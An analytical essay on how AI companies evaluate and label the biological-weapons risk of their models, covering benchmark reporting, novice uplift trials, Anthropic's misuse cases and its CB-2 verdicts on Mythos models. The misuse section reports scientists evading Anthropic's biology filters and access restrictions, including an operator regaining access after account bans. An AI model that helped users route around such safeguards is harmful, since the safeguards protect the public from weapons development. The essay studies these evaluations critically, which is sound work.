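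*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and none of the reports met the other seven. Individual tests met a much smaller share. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

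None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The lack of example questions is hard to excuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers*, which drew on the thinking of its member companies and came out in March 2025, before any of them, recommended publishing one example question per benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

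Missing details can change what a score seems to mean. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to identify *every* correct answer, and o3 then scored 44% against 35% for o1. Comparing OpenAI's 59% with another company's score on the harder version would therefore reveal very little about which model knew more virology.

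It's hard to say whether reporting has improved since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that it was growing more detailed, but they scored only those three reports. Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed embarrassing failures that the company could have kept quiet about. But Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would change the company's mind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites an index of developers' transparency in which the average score fell. The developers were most secretive about training data and computing power, so the fall may have little to do with biology.

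Even full marks on STREAM wouldn't make two labels comparable. The first version of the standard leaves out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, which weighed heavily in the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The research group Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It considers benchmarks the only type of evaluation that is easy to compare between companies.

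For comparing models from different developers, a single tester running the same benchmarks on all of them is more useful than three companies describing their own. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* presents an index that takes roughly this approach, combining a model's results on several biological benchmarks into one score. Outsiders can use it to rank the models, which neither Google's levels nor Anthropic's grades allow. But the score measures only what a model can do, so it would not have changed when Anthropic's filters failed.

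## Evidence on whether labelled models really help novices

Biology tests measure which questions a model can answer, but the first-tier thresholds concern what a beginner can do with those answers. Critics and defenders of the labels disagree most directly about whether labelled models give novices serious help. Nearly every flagship model has a label. If these models do give serious help, nearly all of those labels are justified, but otherwise most of them overstate the risk.

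Only experiments with people can directly measure how much labelled models help novices, and there have been few. On written and computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. In a real laboratory, the best estimate is that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to complete a task, but the range of uncertainty includes no benefit. Both results come from papers dated February 2026, so neither covers Claude Mythos 5, GPT-6 or any other model released since.

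### Two days of planning

In Anthropic's trial of weapon planning, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for the group with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic later added that the plans written with Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures.

A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Anthropic points to how much models had improved by mid-2025, which probably explains most of the difference between the two trials' results. But participants in 2023 used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, while Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trial.

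Anthropic had judged that ratio against two limits, 2.8 times for acceptable risk and 5 times for significant added risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) could not tell where those limits came from. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or said whether 100% was the highest possible score. They pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%, so the higher limit would be impossible to reach if scores stopped at 100%.

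If plans could score no more than 100%, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic called significant, because even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. But a model could have reached the lower limit by scoring 70%. That is only seven points above Opus 4's score, a difference well within the trial's margin of error.

A ratio of this kind also depends heavily on the control group. Anthropic gave the internet-only group's average a margin of 13 percentage points either way. The same 63% score for plans written with Opus 4 would have been 4.2 times an internet-only average of 15%, but 1.8 times an average of 35%.

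Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that it was "not sure" how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. The two limits may have come from that probabilistic model, but outsiders could not check this. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, summarizes the results as meaningful help to novices that fell short of the level for significant risk. This summary matches Anthropic's figures but relies too heavily on the fivefold limit.

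Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply ASL-3. The evidence made it plausible, though not certain, that the model could seriously help amateurs, and that was enough to justify a precautionary label. The trial is much weaker evidence that the label was accurate, because it shows that people with Opus 4 could write better plans but not that they could carry them out and produce a weapon.

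### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Sceptics think the hard part is carrying out a plan. Laboratory biology relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. People pick this up through practice and struggle to put it into words, so a chatbot may not be able to pass it on.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures. Participants with Claude showed no sign of doing better than those with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to the company that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought. The trial was unlikely to reveal uplift, because it was small and the tasks were easy enough that the control group had little room to improve.

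Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025 they studied 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

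The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety and told them what to produce, but did not teach them laboratory technique or tell them how to do the tasks. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were proxies for the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

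The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, which had a label, and Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which did not. GPT-5 became available in August and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial measured how much the models helped as a group and cannot show whether the labelled ones helped more than the others.

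Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance: how many people would complete all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this was one of several comparisons. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

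The cell-growing result also weakens the sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected people without a mentor to find this task difficult, because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement that comes with practice, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded.

### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

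The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less trust than the main measure, but the other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

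The top of that range is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable, but this doesn't show that the models were safe. Anthropic's limit applied to the average mark for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues estimated the chance of completing a practical task.

Small gains could also build up over a long project. If a weapon took five stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 1.42⁵, or about 5.8, which is above Anthropic's upper limit. But this calculation assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the odds at the next, and that AI helps equally with every stage. For the three core tasks together, multiplication would have given a factor of 2.9, but the trial's estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This is probably because capable people tend to succeed at several tasks,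 with or without AI.

Completion rates also don't measure how far people got before failing. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. More of the AI group had started the tasks in the first place.

That may matter more outside a trial, where the number of people who try is not fixed. If AI made attempts three times as common and each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, successes would become 4.2 times as common. The trial gives no estimate of how many more people would try.

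### Why the novices got so little help

Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no better at choosing the right ones.

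This fits the reports of OpenAI's outside experts, who thought ChatGPT agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, but a beginner may not know that anything is wrong.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging novices to ask more questions might not have changed much.

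Critics can fairly say that the first labelled models, together with unlabelled models from the same period, did not help more beginners complete the core tasks. Defenders can reply that models have improved since. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools built for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence work, where the models their participants used did badly. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

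The critics have the stronger argument about the models of mid-2025. The trial supports a modest benefit, which "significantly assist" seems to overstate. For models released a year later, an estimate of 1.4 is probably too low, but the trial cannot show by how much.

### Why written tests now settle little

Uplift looks much larger in work people can do at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of two groups of biology novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long computer task each.

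Across eight benchmarks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, so even on benchmarks, a model's own score overstates how well a novice does with its help.

| Trial | People | Task | AI models | With AI, compared with no AI | Uncertainty |
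|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | A version of Claude | No uplift seen | Too few people to tell |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan, up to two days | Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times the score | 13 points either way on each score |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work, eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | 1.42 times the chance of success per task | 0.74 to 2.62 |
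| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 | Written and computer tasks | Models released before February 2026 | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The ranges in the last two rows do not quite overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The exact figures aren't comparable, because the studies measured different things with different people. A developer that relied on written tests would conclude that its model helps novices far more than the laboratory results suggest.

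Another weakness of benchmarks that test a model with no person involved is that so many new models pass them. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Both o1 and o3 scored well above that even when they had to identify every correct answer, and OpenAI released them before it had labelled any model. Beating the experts on this test therefore can't show that a new model deserves a label.

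In June 2025 Ho and Berg found that, of the three most common public benchmarks, this was the only one models had not largely saturated. They also thought the other two were less relevant. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, often resembled a science quiz. Part of LAB-Bench, a test of research skills, asked models to find errors that its writers had planted in published procedures, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

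Passing a saturated test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In a made-up example where 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A failure is more informative, since it halves the odds, but new flagship models seldom do poorly. Ho and Berg similarly argue that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous.

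The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives stronger reason to take models' written answers seriously. The institute found that models could write accurate protocols for experiments by late 2024, and that such protocols had since proved feasible in a real laboratory. It also rated the best models up to 90% better than human experts at helping with laboratory problems. But someone still has to follow the protocol, and most of the novices in Boston could not complete the harder tasks.

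SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies on biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argues that model evaluations are still useful as weaker evidence. One good reason to agree is that evaluations are faster. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer can run a benchmark before each release and use a low score to clear a weak model, even if a high score is inconclusive.

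### Whether any test still separates labelled models

In mid-2025, long or open-ended tests best separated labelled models from unlabelled ones. Examples include Anthropic's long virology tasks and the literature questions on which ChatGPT agent outscored o3. Shorter virology questions did not separate ChatGPT agent from its predecessors. By October 2025, even the long tasks separated labelled and unlabelled models less well, as the unlabelled Haiku 4.5 nearly reached the ASL-3 mark on one of them.

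Labelled and unlabelled models are hard to compare in 2026 because Haiku 4.5 is the only recent release known to lack a label. It is small and a year old, so a test could separate it from the larger, newer models just by measuring general ability. A more useful test would compare models of similar general ability to find out whether some help beginners more than others. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came closest to such a pair, but only about ten people planned with each.

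A laboratory trial could give one group only labelled models and another only unlabelled ones, but at the completion rates in Boston it would have to be very large. If 6% of one group and 9% of the other would complete the core tasks, the standard formula shows that the trial would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer people if the tasks were easier or if it counted the steps each person completed.

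### The misuse that Anthropic has found

Experiments can't show whether anyone is using AI to work towards a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic published five biological cases from its own platform in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic believed no private company had shared such evidence before.

Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists, so none of the cases is about novices. It doesn't say that any of them intended harm. It was concerned because their research could serve either medicine or weapons, and because they had evaded its restrictions on where people can use Claude.

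Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous:

- **A mosquito-borne virus.** Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The company banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Claude later gave editorial help with documents about the research.
- **Bird flu.** A researcher studying how the virus adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which has the ASL-3 label. The company judged that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with data analysis and with planning studies.

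The bird flu case is the best real-world evidence that the label matters in practice. The stronger protections on labelled models left a persistent expert with only weaker models to use. However, Anthropic itself estimated how much the expert was helped, and outsiders have no comparison to check that estimate against.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters largely let the work proceed. Anthropic said it intended this, because the filters are meant to keep known weapons from novices and these users were scientists working on new compounds. These three cases are more relevant to the higher thresholds than to the first tier.

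Some news outlets claimed more than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, reported that scientific researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", whereas Anthropic had described research that *could* support such weapons. The New York Times used a more careful headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, though "blocked" fits only some of the cases. The article quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity.

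Anthropic took the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern want American models and routinely evade its controls to get them. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of Claude worsening imminent biological threats. It searched 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the five cases involved a novice, which is mildly reassuring. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and would surely have included a beginner who was making real progress towards a weapon. Novices should also be easier to catch, since the company regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user. But Anthropic can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and for eleven months its biological filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations.

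Serious attempts may also be so rare that eight months of monitoring would probably find none, even if AI had greatly increased the danger. Suppose that, without AI, one novice made a serious attempt every 20 years. The chance of seeing none in eight months would be about 97%, and it would still be about 90% if AI tripled the rate. Finding none is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not tripled.

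### What the evidence implies about a longer effort

In Anthropic's threat model, an attacker has up to a year. The company's planning trial lasted at most two days, and the Boston participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, which is about four weeks of full-time work, or roughly a thirteenth of a full-time year.

More time could shrink or increase the advantage from AI, depending on what is holding the beginner back. For example, if a task only takes persistence, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success without AI and a 7% chance with it, success on a single attempt is 1.4 times as likely with AI. After ten attempts, the chances of at least one success are 40% and 52%, a ratio of about 1.3. After 50, they are 92% and 97%, so AI hardly affects whether the person succeeds. It would mainly save time, as it did with growing cells, but that could still matter to someone trying to avoid discovery.

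If a beginner could never get past some stage alone, extra months would help only someone with AI, who would have more chances to succeed. These situations are hard to tell apart in a short trial, because nearly everyone fails at the hard stages, with or without AI.

The Boston trial was also easier than a real attack. Participants did the stages as separate exercises and did not have to combine them into one project. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. The trial therefore gives no evidence about whether AI helps people acquire what they need. Anthropic's planning trial covered acquisition, but only on paper.

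In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt, because participants could not study the tasks between sessions or ask other people for advice. Ho and Berg point out that real attackers may also be more motivated and persistent than people in a study. They suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because one for each release would be too expensive. Repeating the Boston tasks with the models of 2026 and a longer deadline would be a better test of whether the first-tier labels are accurate than another round of written tests.

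## Whether the higher thresholds separate models better

A higher threshold could help distinguish models if nearly every flagship model has the first-tier label. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one for biological risk, meant mainly for models that could help trained people develop new weapons, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that either company had placed a model above it.

The higher labels don't yet separate any flagship model from another. That may be because no model is dangerous enough to qualify, but it may also reflect how Anthropic handles uncertainty. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but left the label off because it was unsure whether the model had crossed it. With CB-1 it did the opposite, applying the label when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

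### What a model must do to cross

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), CB-2 covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now holding back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. A model qualifies if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job, from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make these terms more exact:

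- The weapon must be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes.
- "A small number" of specialists could mean hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new member of the US government's most serious class of biological agents. A model also reaches Critical if it can carry out the full process of making a known or new biological threat with no human involved, once someone has connected it to the right equipment.

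These definitions overlap but aren't the same. A model that could make a known pathogen unaided would be Critical but might not be CB-2, because the weapon wouldn't be novel. "Enabling" an expert may also be a lower bar than replacing one. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances, and a cautious reader of OpenAI's definition might count that as enabling an expert.

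The consequences differ even more. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. OpenAI could therefore lose a model if it applied the Critical label by mistake, whereas the main effect of a mistaken CB-2 label would be to reduce Anthropic's customers' access to biology.

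Google has no biological level above CBRN Uplift Level 1. The level it added in April 2026 is a lower one.

### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

The higher tier has existed in some form since March 2025. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says the original version covered abilities that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By April 2026 the definition no longer mentioned states, and Anthropic changed it again on 26 May. The table compares the April text, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), with the text in force since 26 May.

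| | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| Who gets it | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team |
| To do what | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Design and deploy a novel weapon, end to end |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
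| Compared with what | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The change makes the threshold harder to reach because a model now has to replace a rare specialist, where significant help used to be enough. But the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and wrote that without its safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording Anthropic had just dropped. Under the April text, the model's classification would probably have depended on whether the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. The May text allowed Anthropic to accept that the model gave experts significant help and still place it below the threshold.

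There are good reasons not to read the rewording as an escape, although it looks convenient. Anthropic has admitted that many models already met its higher threshold at face value. It probably meant the older wording, and if so, that wording was coming to apply to every model, as the first tier already did. Anthropic also announced the change on its updates page and gave it a section in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its plan for a CB-2 model is the same, word for word, in both versions of the policy. Mythos 5 got the wider protections anyway, so the rewording probably affected the label much more than the safeguards.

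Declaring the model CB-2 would still have required Anthropic to compare its security publicly with its own recommendation for the industry. Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss which thresholds the company believes it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching industry-wide recommendations. For CB-2, these include security at roughly SL4, the second-highest of five levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic had only ASL-3 security, and it conceded in the Mythos 5 system card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt might have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

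### Mythos 5 near the border

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the higher tier in February. It also placed Mythos 5 below that tier, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with previous models. It thought AI might now be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

An exercise on crop disease gave the strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

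This comes close to testing the CB-2 question of whether a team with the model can manage without the specialist. But six teams is a very small sample. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalists would take both of the top two places 20% of the time by luck. The result is therefore consistent with Mythos 5 having erased the specialists' advantage, but it does little to rule out a modest remaining lead. Anthropic also reported no results for teams working without the model, so it is unclear how large the specialists' lead would have been without it.

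The experts who tested the model for dangerous abilities called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to plan catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic considered two of the model's weaknesses most disqualifying. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely came up with anything reviewers thought was new. It also had poor strategic judgement, following whatever approach the user suggested and sometimes carrying out plans after noticing flaws in them. The company couldn't test the model's designs in a laboratory before release, so it had no direct evidence about whether any would work.

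Anthropic restricted biology on Fable 5 despite the verdict. In its August post on the filters, the company argued that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive weapons programmes. If so, filters that catch only obvious weapons requests would miss many of the people CB-2 concerns.

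### The evidence on Mythos 5.1

In September Anthropic again placed its newest model below CB-2 and applied the same expanded safeguards. The Mythos 5.1 system card contains the most detailed public evidence for a judgment about whether a model reaches a second-tier threshold.

Outside experts rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it provides rare, crucial insight that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median was 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score closest to the definition of CB-2.

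The chemists disagreed more. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third rated it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. Counting the first two as 3s gives a median of 3 and an average of 2. With only three chemists, one dissenter can change the apparent result by a whole level.

Anthropic also repeated the crop-disease exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

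Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It thought specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Anthropic agreed. The specialists' slight recovery since June probably doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 was worse than Mythos 5, since one strong or weak team could have caused it.

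A model can nearly close the gap between specialists and generalists and still fall short of CB-2, partly because a two-day plan to protect a crop is much easier than designing, testing and deploying a weapon. Graders also score the plan without testing it in a laboratory, where a real project would have to work.

### A test with a human baseline

The best comparison with people comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that had given the same design problem to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Each participant received RNA sequences with measured scores but no explanation of what the scores meant. They had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score as highly as possible. People had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens,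 the small chunks of text that AI models process, and made eight separate attempts.

Anthropic set two thresholds in advance. The model's average had to beat the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants, or about 43 people, to pass the lower one, and the best human to pass the upper one. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design. On prediction it also beat the 90th percentile, or about 51 people, and one of its eight attempts beat every participant.

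That is impressive, but Dyno could pick out the best attempt because it already knew the right answers. Someone working on a new problem would need experiments or good judgement to choose between the eight answers, so a single winning attempt would be less useful to them. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences.

The test also does little to separate the company's best models, since Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached comparable results on design. A second Dyno test, which has no human baseline, has models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. By June, every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards had beaten its reference score. Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-range model from February, so passing that mark is very weak evidence that a model is close to CB-2.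 The automated tests for the higher tier are starting to saturate before any model has reached it.

Anthropic therefore relied heavily on people's descriptions of the model's weaknesses. It added two weaknesses to the two it had found in Mythos 5, and considered these disqualifying for CB-2 as well. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers. It also presented guesses as firm figures and drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

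Testers who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. If it takes a specialist to notice the errors, a team using the model still needs one. Anthropic's own science fellows, who joined the testing for the first time, also had to use their expertise to ask the model the right questions. It did a good deal of the design work, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

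Many testers, however, used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Because the verdict depends on those weaknesses, exaggerating them would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model but said the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

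### What an outside review found

An independent review of the public evidence, published in September 2026, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected to how the company had reached that conclusion.

The reviewers thought the verdict depended too much on the subjective judgements of a very small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and wanted Anthropic to recruit more. They also warned that slow, expert-run tests may become impractical as models improve faster, and noted that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

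The reviewers suspected that the RNA task also underestimated the model. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model's million tokens would have cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Anthropic pays researchers in the field roughly $150 to $250 an hour, so two to three hours of their work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much. This gap is slightly larger than the reviewers' estimate, but it would narrow if it included the cost of the powerful processor the model also had.

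Anthropic's results give this objection some support. In a second version of the task, each model could read eight earlier attempts with their scores and had 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. It got the extra time and the earlier attempts together, so it's unclear which helped, but the standard version evidently understated what the model could do. The improvement probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the faults Anthropic considered disqualifying were in judgement and originality, which the task barely tests.

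The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological evidence. This is a fair complaint about any model, but it is more serious here because the evidence is a few experts' impressions of a model that the public can't use in the same form. Readers can compare a benchmark score with the scores of other models, but they have to trust the company's account of what the experts said.

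### The verdicts up to December 2026

| Model | Date | Verdict on the higher tier | Wider biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Below | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Below, but near the border | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Below | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sept 2026 | Below, with some uncertainty | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | Below | Yes |

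All five entries in the verdict column are the same. Anthropic placed Opus 5 in the same tier as Mythos 5 but gave Opus 5 looser safeguards. As with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a model's safeguards are a better sign than its label of how much it worries the company.

Anthropic also kept its models below CB-2 in the August Risk Report. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that this rating was substantially uncertain, according to a summary on Webull, an investing platform.

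OpenAI's record is even more uniform, since none of its models is known to have been rated Critical. GPT-6.2 scored slightly higher on the tests for that level, which suggests that the models may be getting closer to it, but the label can't show how much closer.

### Doubt counts in opposite directions

The Mythos 5 system card handles doubt differently for CB-1 and CB-2. For CB-1, Anthropic wrote that the model's strength compared with earlier ones would put it over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks and because getting the best out of a model takes expertise.

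That second argument is sound, but it also applies to beginners, who lack the expertise to get the best out of a model and have to work in the real world. Anthropic cited the gap between tests and reality when it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but it placed none of its recent top models below CB-1, despite a similar gap.

Anthropic's rules used to treat the two tiers more alike. For both, the company had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and in May 2025 it ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Under the current policy, Anthropic only has to discuss whether it *believes* it has crossed a threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* calls the result a structural bias towards "not crossed". The proposals for intermediate warning levels rest on the same argument.

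Anthropic had already done something similar for AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating that research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It still published the kind of risk report that the higher level would have required. In both cases Anthropic took extra precautions because it was unsure, but reserved the label for models it believed had crossed the threshold.

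Suppose a company applies the CB-1 label to any model with more than a 1% chance of being over the CB-1 threshold, but applies the CB-2 label only to models with more than a 50% chance of being over the CB-2 threshold. (Anthropic gives no such figures.) A model with a 5% chance of being over CB-2 and one with a 45% chance would then get the same label. "Below CB-2" would mean only that the company thought the model was more likely than not to be below that threshold.

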